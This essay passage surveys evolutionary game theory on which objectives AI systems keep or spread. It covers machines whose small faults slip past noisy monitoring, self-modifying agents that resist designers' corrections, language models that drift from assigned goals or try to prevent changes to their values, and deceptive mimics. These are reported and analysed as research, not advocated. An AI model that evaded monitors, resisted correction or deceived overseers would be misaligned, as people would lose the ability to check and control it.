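which is highest when s = (30 − t)/4. The only pair of bonuses that are best responses to each other is 6 and 6. Each firm then makes 12 units and earns 72. If one firm dropped its bonus, its profit would fall to 64. So "profit plus 6 per unit" is a Nash equilibrium of the contest between objectives, although both firms would earn more if both pursued profit alone. (Their customers are better off, because the price is lower.)

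The bonus raises A's profit only if B can see it. If B doesn't know about A's bonus of 7.5 and keeps making 10 units, A makes 13.75 units and its profit drops to about 86. A smaller bonus can still raise A's average profit if B sees it only occasionally. With a 10 per cent chance that B sees it, a bonus of 0.67 adds about 0.11, provided A knows when B has seen it.

### Why small distortions can pay

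The duopoly is an example of a general result. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) considers games in which players see each other's objectives and choose from a continuous range of actions, and payoffs vary smoothly. It proves that in almost every such game with a suitable equilibrium, and for almost every way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of distortion raises that player's material payoff. A population in which higher-earning objectives spread therefore doesn't settle on pure payoff maximisation.

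For example, with a bonus of 0.3, A makes 10.2 units instead of 10, and B responds by making 9.9. If B had stayed at 10, A's profit would have fallen by only 0.04, because profit hardly changes near its maximum. B's cut of 0.1 units adds 1.02 to A's profit, for a net gain of 0.98.

The theorem doesn't establish which direction of distortion is beneficial. In the duopoly, a slightly spiteful firm, which wants its rival to earn less, would gain because it would make more units and its rival would make fewer. A slightly altruistic firm would lose for the opposite reason.

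*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), a companion paper by the same economists, works out where such a contest ends. Its formula gives a bonus of 6 for this duopoly, as a limiting case, and a population that starts with a wide range of bonuses converges to it. In other games, the players can end up better off. If each unit that one firm makes raised the other's price by 0.5 instead of lowering it by 1, the bonus would settle at about 2.7, and each firm's profit would rise from 400 to about 417.

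These results suggest one way sentience could affect the contest. Heifetz and colleagues mention the economist Robert Frank's argument that emotions can work as commitments. A person whose anger is easy to see may deter others from cheating her, even if retaliating would leave her worse off. But she benefits because other people believe she will retaliate, so an insentient system would benefit too if others could see that it would retaliate.

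### When any objective can enter

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible objective to compete. Random pairs of players play a game with finitely many actions. If players can see each other's objectives, a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if both players used it. If objectives are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium of that game is stable.

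The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how an inefficient outcome becomes unstable when players can see each other's objectives. Suppose that everyone is an egoist and defects. Then a few *conditional cooperators* arrive. They want to match the other player's move, and they prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When they meet an egoist, they expect defection and defect too, so both players earn 1. When they meet each other, they can cooperate and earn 3. If they make up 2 per cent of the population, they average 1.04 and the egoists average 1. The economist Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion in 1990, and it became known as a *secret handshake*.

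Once conditional cooperators are common, a visible egoist earns 1 because they defect against him. But unconditional altruists would earn 3, the same as the conditional cooperators, and could spread by chance, just as players who always cooperate can spread among tit-for-tat players. Efficiency is necessary for stability here but not always sufficient.

If objectives are hidden, a rare conditional cooperator can't recognise others like it. It expects almost everyone to defect, so it defects too and gains nothing. In a cooperative population, a hidden egoist would earn 5 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only stable outcome.

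The duopoly ended inefficiently even though the firms could see each other's objectives. The reason is that the only objectives allowed were profit plus some bonus per unit. If any objective can enter, the bonus of 6 is no longer safe. Consider a firm that wants profit plus 6 per unit, plus an extra 50 whenever both firms make exactly 7.5 units. Against an ordinary firm with a bonus of 6, it makes 12 units and earns a profit of 72, because the ordinary firm would never settle for 7.5. Against its own kind, it can make 7.5 units and earn 112.5. The extra 50 is enough to stop either from deviating, since that would otherwise gain them about 46. (Outputs would have to come in, say, half units to fit the theorem's requirement of finitely many actions.)

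Someone who claims that an objective is stable must say which rivals they tested it against. A proof that the golden rule beats plain egoism wouldn't show that it beats every other objective.

Humans and AI systems also don't form a single population. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the theory to players with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers. When players can see each other's objectives, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, meaning no change could help one side without hurting the other. A game can have many such outcomes, and some may be much better for one side. If there is a small chance that players can't see each other's objectives, Pareto efficiency isn't guaranteed, because an improvement that helps only one side may fail to displace the old outcome.

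### Meeting one's own kind

Even hidden objectives can favour cooperation if players with the same objective tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, find that a mixture of selfishness and morality is then stable. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against y, a player with this objective maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The second term is what the player would get if everyone did as it does, which is close to the golden rule. The weight κ runs from 0 (pure selfishness) to 1 (pure morality of this kind). Alger and Weibull show that the stable weight equals the *index of assortativity*, which is roughly the chance that a rare type meets its own kind.

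In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 and defecting against one at 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so it prefers to cooperate if κ is above 1/2. Material payoffs give the same threshold. In a cooperative population where players meet their own type with probability σ, a rare defector earns 5(1 − σ) + σ = 5 − 4σ on average, which is less than the cooperators' 3 if σ is above 1/2.

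This gives some support to Chaubard's hope for the golden rule, but the support depends on which agents meet each other, not on how intelligent they are. If agents are matched at random, the stable weight on morality is zero. Copies of one AI model might meet each other often, which would favour moral behaviour towards each other, but they might treat humans differently if they could tell humans from copies.

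Applied to the two firms, the results are:

| Objectives that can compete | Visible? | Matching | Predicted output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit plus a bonus per unit | Yes | Random | 12 | 72 |
| Any | Yes | Random | 7.5, if any outcome is stable | 112.5 |
| Any | No | Random | 10 | 100 |
| Any | No | Like meets like half the time | About 8.6 | About 110 |

The material game is the same in every row.

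### Mimicry and deception

If a visible objective brings better treatment, other players gain by faking it. A mimic would signal that it wants to cooperate and then defect on anyone who believed it. Biologists have found many examples of mimicry among animals, so it isn't safe to assume that signs of an objective stay reliable.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), the ability to deceive evolves together with objectives. Each player has an objective and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two players of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the other player's objective and chooses what that player believes about the deceiver's next move. Without deception, both players see each other's objectives.

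Heller and Mohlin prove that only efficient outcomes can be stable in games without special coincidences among their payoffs. If players in such a game also have a way to punish, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the *effective cost of deception*. That cost is the lowest available ratio of the cost of extra sophistication to the chance that it lets a player deceive the least sophisticated players.

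In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who deviates from mutual cooperation gains 2. Suppose that extra sophistication lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 per round. If it deceives a cooperator 20 per cent of the time, the player loses 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each successful deception, which is more than the gain of 2, so cooperation is stable. If it works half the time, the loss is only 1, and cooperation isn't stable. No other outcome can be stable either, so the population then has no stable state.

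This is another difficulty for the argument that enough intelligence leads to the golden rule. If greater intelligence makes deception easier or more effective, it can destabilise cooperation. It could also protect potential victims, because deception in this model requires the deceiver to be more sophisticated than its target. The risk therefore depends on the gap in sophistication between the two sides, and humans dealing with a superintelligence would be the less sophisticated side.

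### Choosing partners

Random matching also prevents altruists from protecting themselves by avoiding egoists. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) lets players choose their partners. In its model, a set of partnerships is stable if each pair plays an equilibrium and no two players would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Pairs can also toss a coin to decide who takes which role.

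This reverses the result of the first contest between altruists and egoists. When players can see each other's objectives, an altruist who cares about the total payoff prefers an altruist as a partner (a total of 6) to an egoist (a total of 5). Altruists therefore pair up and earn 3 each, while the egoists are left to pair with each other and earn 1 each.

But altruism can fail when the efficient outcome is unequal. Suppose each partner can *yield* or *take*. If one yields and the other takes, they get 2 and 8. If both take, they get 3 each, and if both yield, they get less than 10 in total. Taking is always better for an egoist, so two egoists get 3 each. An altruist accepts any arrangement that totals 10, even one in which it always yields, so some altruists can end up with 2 while their partners get 8. Egoism and altruism can each lose to a rival objective whose holders take turns yielding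 and average 5.

Wang and Wu identify two kinds of objective that never do worse than a rival in their model when objectives are visible. A *morally constrained selfish* player cares about its own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as possible, and it leaves a partner who takes too much. A *parochial efficient* player cares about the pair's total payoff when its partner has the same objective, and places no value on any outcome with other partners.

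If objectives are hidden, only the parochial objective keeps this advantage. A morally constrained selfish player with a bad partner may be afraid to leave, because the next one might be worse. A parochial player stuck with a different type has nothing to lose by looking for its own type. The objective that does best under the widest conditions values cooperation highly, but only within its own group, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who hopes that selection will produce benevolence.

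### Machines that make machines

Jeffrey Ely, one of the economists behind the 2007 theorems on visible and hidden objectives, later applied similar reasoning to AI. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms buy machines that run on AI software. Each machine turns electricity into output, and its software divides that output between goods for people and new machines that carry a copy of the same software. Humans can unplug a machine but can't rewrite its code.

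An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its output for people. For example, if 1,000 machines share all the available electricity and produce 2,000 units a year, 1,000 of those units are replacement machines and people get the other 1,000. Because electricity is limited, 3,000 machines might produce only 3,000 units a year, all of which would be needed as replacements.

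Now a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself. If buyers can read its code perfectly, the market can set its price at zero. A firm that gave it enough power to make extra copies would then lose money, so the error wouldn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, the faulty one gets as much electricity as the others and multiplies faster.

In the intermediate case, buyers see a noisy measurement of how many machines each machine made. Ely and Szentes prove that any noise, however small, makes the efficient economy unstable. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only more machines, leaving nothing for people.

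A machine with a small fault can escape control because the fault is hard to detect. Suppose the measurement error never exceeds 0.1 in either direction and follows a triangular distribution centred on zero, so errors near 0.1 are rare. A normal machine makes one copy, so any reading above 1.1 reveals a faulty one. A machine that makes 1 per cent more copies than normal gives such a reading only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if humans destroy all its offspring whenever that happens, its numbers grow by about 0.5 per cent per generation and double in about 140 generations. A machine that made 5 per cent more copies would be caught 12.5 per cent of the time, and its line would die out.

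Better monitoring greatly slows this process. If the measurement were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing fault would take about 14,000 generations to double. The theorem proves that the efficient economy is unstable but not how quickly it fails, so humans might have time to intervene.

The theorem also depends on two assumptions about monitoring. The first is that large errors become gradually rarer towards the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine with 1 per cent more copies would trigger the alarm 5 per cent of the time and die out. The second is that buyers pay the same for every machine with a reading in the normal range, because in equilibrium they are certain that all such machines are sound. A more suspicious regulator could destroy the offspring of every machine with a reading above 1.08. In the triangular example, this would eliminate 2 per cent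 of sound machines' offspring and 4.5 per cent of faulty machines' offspring, which is more than enough to cancel the faulty machines' advantage.

### Whether AI development is Darwinian enough

The machines in this model don't compete with humans directly, but in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems will. He points out that natural selection can occur outside biology, wherever individuals vary and some tend to leave more copies than others. AI systems vary, and people copy the successful ones. He expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. The most successful systems would then tend to be selfish, even if nobody wanted them to be.

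In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this form of selection may not be Darwinian enough to have that effect. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it from above. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose which animals reproduce and can favour docility. They leave aside a separate argument for the same danger, that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal.

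Domestication fairly describes much current AI development. A few companies design each generation of models, test them and decide which to release. But intelligent direction doesn't guarantee a good result. Even if the owners of the two firms chose their bonuses deliberately and with perfect foresight, both would still end up with 72 instead of 100. Humans also select the machines in Ely and Szentes's model, by deciding which ones to buy and power.

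A breeder can select for docility because a dog that bites is easy to identify. But a developer who selects for good behaviour in tests will also keep a model that behaves well only when it expects a test. The reply to Hendrycks is therefore most convincing when developers can check the objective itself and can reject a profitable model that fails the check without losing ground to competitors.

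## Test the objective when the system can change it

In those contests, buyers, developers or natural selection determined which objectives spread. Under reading (c) of the original claim, the system can rewrite its own objective, so it makes the choice itself. Altruism and egoism both passed that test earlier, because an altruist and an egoist would each refuse a pill that swapped their objectives. The same reasoning applies to many other objectives.

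### One system or several selves

A single system deciding whether to rewrite its objective faces a decision problem, not a game. It picks the best of its options, and there is no other player whose strategy we could hold fixed, so calling its objective a Nash equilibrium is meaningless unless we specify a second player.

We can add players by treating the system today and the system tomorrow as separate players. The economist Robert Strotz analysed people this way in 1955 to explain why they abandon their own plans. Suppose that a system gives today's payoffs full weight and all later payoffs half weight, and that a job has a payoff of −6 on Tuesday and 8 on Wednesday. Monday's self values the job at (8 − 6)/2 = 1 and plans to do it, but Tuesday's self values it at 8/2 − 6 = −2 and cancels.

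In the game between these selves, the job doesn't get done. But if Monday's self could rewrite Tuesday's objective, it would make Tuesday's self weigh Tuesday and Wednesday equally, so this objective isn't stable when the system can change it. With a constant discount factor, as in the repeated games above, the selves agree about every plan, and treating them as separate players adds little.

### Why a system would keep its objective

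In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books and considers a change that would give it the goal of burning them. Its future self would then work against everything it now wants. The agent can judge the change only by its present objective, and by that standard the change is terrible.

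Some philosophers deny that rationality requires this. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent doesn't fail to take the means to its goal by abandoning it, because the agent still pursues the goal before the change and no longer has it afterwards. This objection seems strongest when an objective lapses. A system that deliberately rewrites its objective acts while it still has the old one, and it passes up an option that would have served the old objective better.

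### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. Let u and π be the agent's current utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be those it would have after a rewrite. All three kinds maximise expected total discounted utility, but they calculate it differently.

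- A *hedonistic* agent adds up u′. It judges each future moment by the objective it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent adds up u and assumes that it will go on following π. It overlooks the effect of the rewrite on its own behaviour.
- A *realistic* agent adds up u and predicts that it will follow π′.

In the paper's example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent wins 60 per cent of its games before the rewrite and 5 per cent afterwards, because all moves then have equal utility for it. Suppose also that a win is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so a steady payoff is worth ten times its amount per game.

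| Agent | Value of keeping u | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | Keep |

Only the realistic agent reliably keeps its objective. The hedonistic agent rewrites its objective and may then care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score. The ignorant agent might damage its own play by accident because it values the options equally.

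Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its *original* utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't modify its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected value. But that rule would also stop the ignorant agent, which values changing and keeping its utility function equally, because the rule breaks the tie in favor of keeping it. The 2016 theorem holds however the realistic agent breaks ties.

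The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent knows exactly what each modification would do.
- The agent's observations don't depend on its modifications, so nobody else reacts to them.
- Nobody else changes the agent's utility function.
- The agent optimises perfectly.

The last condition matters more than it may seem. Suppose the chess agent accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best. It could then accept a modification that leaves its play unchanged for 39 games and ruins it from then on, because a loss that far away lowers the plan's present value by only 0.09.

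### Almost any objective survives

This theorem doesn't depend on chess. If u counted paperclips or acts of kindness instead of wins, a realistic agent would compare the same kinds of totals and keep its objective for the same reason. So the argument doesn't show that one particular objective is the stable one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that beneficial goals won't emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, and that designers have to build them in.

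This kind of stability is also unwelcome if the designers specify the utility function badly. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct it. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will prefer to become one that has stopped learning.

Chaubard expects a self-aware AI to rewrite its objective instead. In *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence*, he argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see that turning everything into paperclips is futile and irrational. But it is futile only by some other standard, because a system that values only paperclips would consider it a complete success.

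His example of bored champions doesn't show that an objective has changed either. A chess champion who takes up philanthropy may have wanted challenge and admiration all along and found a better source of both, in which case only the strategy would have changed.

But if he is right that capable systems replace their objectives, an equilibrium proof with fixed payoffs stops applying when they do, because the payoffs represent the objectives. For example, if one of two cooperating altruists gets bored and becomes an egoist, it defects. The proof that both would cooperate was correct, but only for the payoffs they had as altruists.

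A new proof would have to cover how objectives change, and changing them out of boredom doesn't support Chaubard's argument. If a system drops each objective once it has mastered it, picks the next at random from ten that include the golden rule, and spends the same amount of time on each, it spends a tenth of its time on the golden rule.

He does suggest one thing that could favour the golden rule. A system that can predict its own pain or fear could use the same model to predict how its actions affect others, which he calls empathy. This is the most direct role for sentience in his argument. But predicting someone's pain changes what a system does only if its objective already gives that pain some weight. The objective could also favour causing pain, and accurate predictions would then help the system cause it, as they help a torturer.

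### Where the argument for keeping an objective fails

**Other agents may reward a visible change.** A firm could earn more by visibly adopting a sales bonus, and Miller and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI that wants others to believe its promises. In their example, the AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Suppose her being nice is worth 10 to the AI and costs her 3, and the reward costs the AI 4 and is worth 6 to her. Once she has been nice, the AI does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and isn't nice, so the AI gets nothing.

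If the AI visibly gives itself a penalty of 5 for breaking promises, it prefers paying (6) to cheating (10 − 5 = 5). Alice is then nice, so the AI gets 6 by its old objective instead of 0. The AI has no reason to remove the penalty afterwards, because it would judge the removal by its new objective, which still values cheating at only 5. But before the change, its old objective would have favoured faking the penalty, which would have earned it 10. Alice would therefore have to check that the AI hasn't hidden a mechanism that restores the old objective later. Miller and colleagues add that an AI far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to make such a change.

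Threats, like rewards, can give a system a reason to change its objective. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If refusing would mean even fewer paperclips, the maximiser should obey. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather keep part of its original goals than be destroyed. In these cases, which objective survives depends on who has the power to make the threat or offer.

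**The objective may be vague or refer to itself.** Omohundro gives the example of a utility function that measures how long the utility function stored inside the system has the value zero. The best way for the system to maximise it is to replace the stored function with one that is always zero. He also notes that a system might delete parts of its utility function to save storage if it never expects to use them.

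Vagueness is probably more common. Suppose a system aims to "make people happy" and has only met cases where happy people smile. It could make its objective more precise by aiming at smiles or at satisfaction with life. Both versions fit everything it has done so far, so its present objective may not favour either. Keeping the objective could then lead to two very different futures.

It can also be hard to tell whether an objective has changed. A chess program that raises its own count of wins without playing may seem to have given up the goal of winning at chess. Miller and colleagues would say that its goal was to raise the count all along, and that we misidentified it.

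**Training may change a system without the system choosing the change.** The theorem doesn't cover this case, which is the normal one for today's language models. Developers decide what to train a model on, and training adjusts it whether or not the result would rate well under the model's current objective.

### Experiments on goal drift

Recent experiments test whether language models keep a goal during long tasks or after further training. They don't let a model choose whether to rewrite its objective, so they provide little evidence on whether Omohundro's argument is correct. They do show whether current systems' goals are stable enough for an analysis with fixed payoffs.

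Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news articles pushed for the other. Drift was scored from 0, meaning that a model invested in line with its goal as much as it did without this pressure, to 1, the worst possible score. Over 30 rounds, models given a plain statement of the goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models to pursue only their assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

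In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some longer than 90,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Most of it disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying patterns in their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation weren't statistically significant.

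*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when these models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had steered away from its goal, many kept steering it the same way. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this across the fund-management tests. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put insured patients first, most models returned to the assigned goal after taking over, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

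Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This doesn't establish that the models were preserving their goal, because they may not have noticed the new instructions or may have given more weight to their own earlier actions.

The newest evidence suggests that agents rarely lose track of the goal in ordinary long tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built video games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, and none of the tested systems drifted from the task. On large projects, the share of gpt-6.1-sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 per cent in the last quarter, but all of its work still served the goal. Most departures came from changes approved after it wrote the plan. More generally,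 *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation.

An assigned goal is less secure when it conflicts with values the system learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with ten runs per condition. The instructions favoured one value over another, and comments in the code argued for the opposite. When the instructions told GPT-5 mini to put efficiency before security, it complied at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. It hardly drifted when the instructions favoured security. The direction of drift varied between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

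Values from training aren't fixed either. Arike and colleagues note earlier research which found that language models sometimes try, unprompted, to prevent changes to their values. But developers can still change those values, even by accident. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They then trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples.

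On 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, the model scored 60.2 per cent before this further training. The helpfulness copy scored 35.7 per cent and the coding copy 65.2 per cent, which wasn't significantly different from the original score. Another model graded the answers, so the scores measure what the copies wrote about animals, not how they would act. General helpfulness training wasn't meant to make the model less compassionate, but it lowered the score by about two-fifths.

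## Compare the prediction with how agents behave

An equilibrium proof describes idealised agents. Language models drift from assigned goals and don't always act on their own rankings of outcomes, so anyone with a proof still has to compare its prediction with how real agents behave.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, compares predicted with actual behavior for a population of AI agents that could keep everything it produces or give humans a share. He first works out which agents can withstand selfish rivals, then has language models play the same game.

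### A farming game

Each agent runs a farm that grows barley or hops. Barley farmers and hops farmers meet in random pairs, and each can see the other's principles. If both agree to trade, they make beer. Each farm then sends some of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die in every round, and new farms replace them. Farms that invest more are more likely to own the new farms, which copy their owner's principles. A farm that gives beer to humans therefore tends to leave fewer copies of itself, and the gift doesn't help other farms either.

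*Selfish* farms keep all their beer and trade with anyone. There are four types that share:

- An *altruist* shares with humans and trades with anyone.
- An *enforcer* shares, and refuses to trade with farms that don't.
- A *norm enforcer* shares, and also refuses to trade with any farm that lacks its full set of rules, including this one.
- A *pragmatic enforcer* behaves like a norm enforcer when its type is in a large majority, and like a selfish farm when it isn't.

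If sharing means giving away half, a selfish farm among altruists trades as often as the others but invests twice as much, so it spreads.

Enforcers fail in two steps. An altruist among enforcers does exactly as well as they do, so altruism can spread by chance. Once there are enough altruists to trade with, selfish farms can spread too. Defectors got into the tit-for-tat population in the same way. Adding a rule against trading with altruists leaves the same problem, because nobody enforces whichever rule comes last.

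Norm enforcement avoids this problem because a farm that drops any part of the rule counts as a deviant. If a fraction ε of farms deviates, each norm enforcer invests (1 − s)(1 − ε) on average, where s is the share that goes to humans. A deviant can trade only with other deviants, so it invests at most ε. With s = 1/2, norm enforcers invest more than deviants while ε is below 1/3. A population of norm enforcers is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning here that it recovers from any small invasion.

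It isn't stochastically stable, so it doesn't keep its place in the long run if rare mutations never stop. Selfish farms can take over from norm enforcers once they exceed a third of the population, but norm enforcers need more than two-thirds to take over from selfish farms. For N farms of these two types, with equally rare mutations in both directions, Chassang proves that the long-run share of norm enforcers is

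(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹).

With ten farms that share half, (1/2)⁹ is 1/512, so the long-run share is 1/513, or about 0.2 per cent. A single selfish mutant has a 2.6 per cent chance of taking over a population of norm enforcers, compared with about 0.005 per cent for a single norm enforcer in a selfish population.

### What the simulated farms did

In the simulation, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions for 100 farms. Each farm had a written constitution of up to ten principles. Altruists had to return at least half of their beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. Enforcers also had to reject partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40 per cent, and norm enforcers had to reject partners who weren't selective in the same way.

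Forty farms changed hands in every round. Each farm also had a one in four chance that the program would overwrite one of its ten slots, based only on the latest round. Every farm then revised its whole constitution to record what it had learned, such as which seeds grew best. The constitution was the farm's only memory, so notes about seeds competed for space with commitments to humans.

Chassang ran this for 100 rounds, ten times from each starting constitution:

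| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

These shares cover all 100 rounds. By the last 20 rounds, the first three populations were sending humans only about 6 per cent of their beer.

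The theory correctly predicted that altruism would erode fastest, and that norm enforcement would last longer but eventually fail. It missed several other things.

Norm enforcers sent a larger share to humans than ordinary enforcers did, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. They sent hardly any more beer, because they turned down so many trades. The stability analysis covers which type survives, but humans would presumably care more about how much beer they receive.

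The farms also moved away from sharing gradually, rather than switching to pure selfishness. Their commitments weakened, became conditional or were replaced by notes about seeds. The habit of refusing trades continued after the sharing it was supposed to protect had ended.

The prediction and the simulation differ most in how fast the population collapses. With 100 farms instead of ten, the formula gives a selfish mutant about four chances in a billion billion of taking over from norm enforcers. If mutations were rare, such a population would last practically for ever. The simulated population collapsed within 100 rounds, probably because its constitutions changed all the time. So the theorem predicted the right outcome, but the simulation reached it in a different way.

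Some of the decline may not involve selection. The program overwrites each slot with a probability of 2.5 per cent per round. If this were the only cause of the decline, and farms gave away half their beer until they lost their original sharing rule and nothing afterwards, humans would get about 18 per cent of the beer over 100 rounds and about 5 per cent in the last 20. The altruists' result was below 18 per cent and the enforcers' was above it, which fits the idea that selection works against sharing and that enforcement slows this selection. But measuring how much selection contributed would require a control run that handed out new farms at random.

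### Enforcers that wait for a majority

Chassang used the failure of norm enforcement to design the pragmatic type. Norm enforcers do badly when they are a minority because they give beer away and refuse most of their potential partners. Pragmatic enforcers do neither until there are enough of them.

His theorem requires that pragmatic farms not start refusing outsiders until they make up at least half of the population, and not start sharing until they make up at least 1/(2 − s) of it, which is two-thirds if they eventually share half. Under these conditions, they invest at least as much as selfish farms at every mix of the two types, and as mutations become rare, the population spends at least half of its time in the all-pragmatic state. In a population of ten farms, if pragmatic farms start refusing outsiders when they make up 50 per cent of the population, start sharing at 85 per cent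 and share half from 95 per cent, the figure is about 99 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for norm enforcers.

In the simulation, pragmatic enforcers sent humans about 25 per cent more beer than norm enforcers did. Their sharing still declined over time, which the theorem doesn't predict. The theorem assumes that farms regain a lost principle as easily as they lose one, but accidental changes are more likely to weaken a sentence about humans than to restore it. The simulated constitution was also only a rough version of the theoretical type. It required farms to give 30 per cent even when their partner had no commitment to sharing, and to relax their trading rules when the average share fell below 40 per cent.

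The ranking was the same in ten runs per constitution with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with shares of 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 per cent. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, pragmatic enforcers again came first, but ordinary enforcers did slightly better than norm enforcers under one method of overwriting principles.

In the theoretical version of the pragmatic strategy, humans get nothing while its followers are a minority. The strategy also depends on farms being able to see each other's real principles, so a convincing mimic could defeat it.

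### Cooperation in the repeated dilemma

Most game experiments with language models use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When that game is likely to continue, both cooperation and permanent defection are equilibria, so a high cooperation rate neither supports nor refutes the theory. An experiment is more informative if it includes a condition where cooperation is not an equilibrium.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments among 24 agents with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most of the agents followed standard strategies such as tit-for-tat, but two used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. After each of five phases, the strategies that had scored well became more common.

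Depending on the tournament, a match ended after each round with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Permanent retaliation sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least 1/2, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two tournaments but not in the third.

| Chance that the match ends | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
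|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini followed the theory, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most where it made least sense to do so. In that tournament Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. So the theory predicted which behaviour would survive, but not how GPT-4o mini would behave. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, so the population figures may be partly due to luck.

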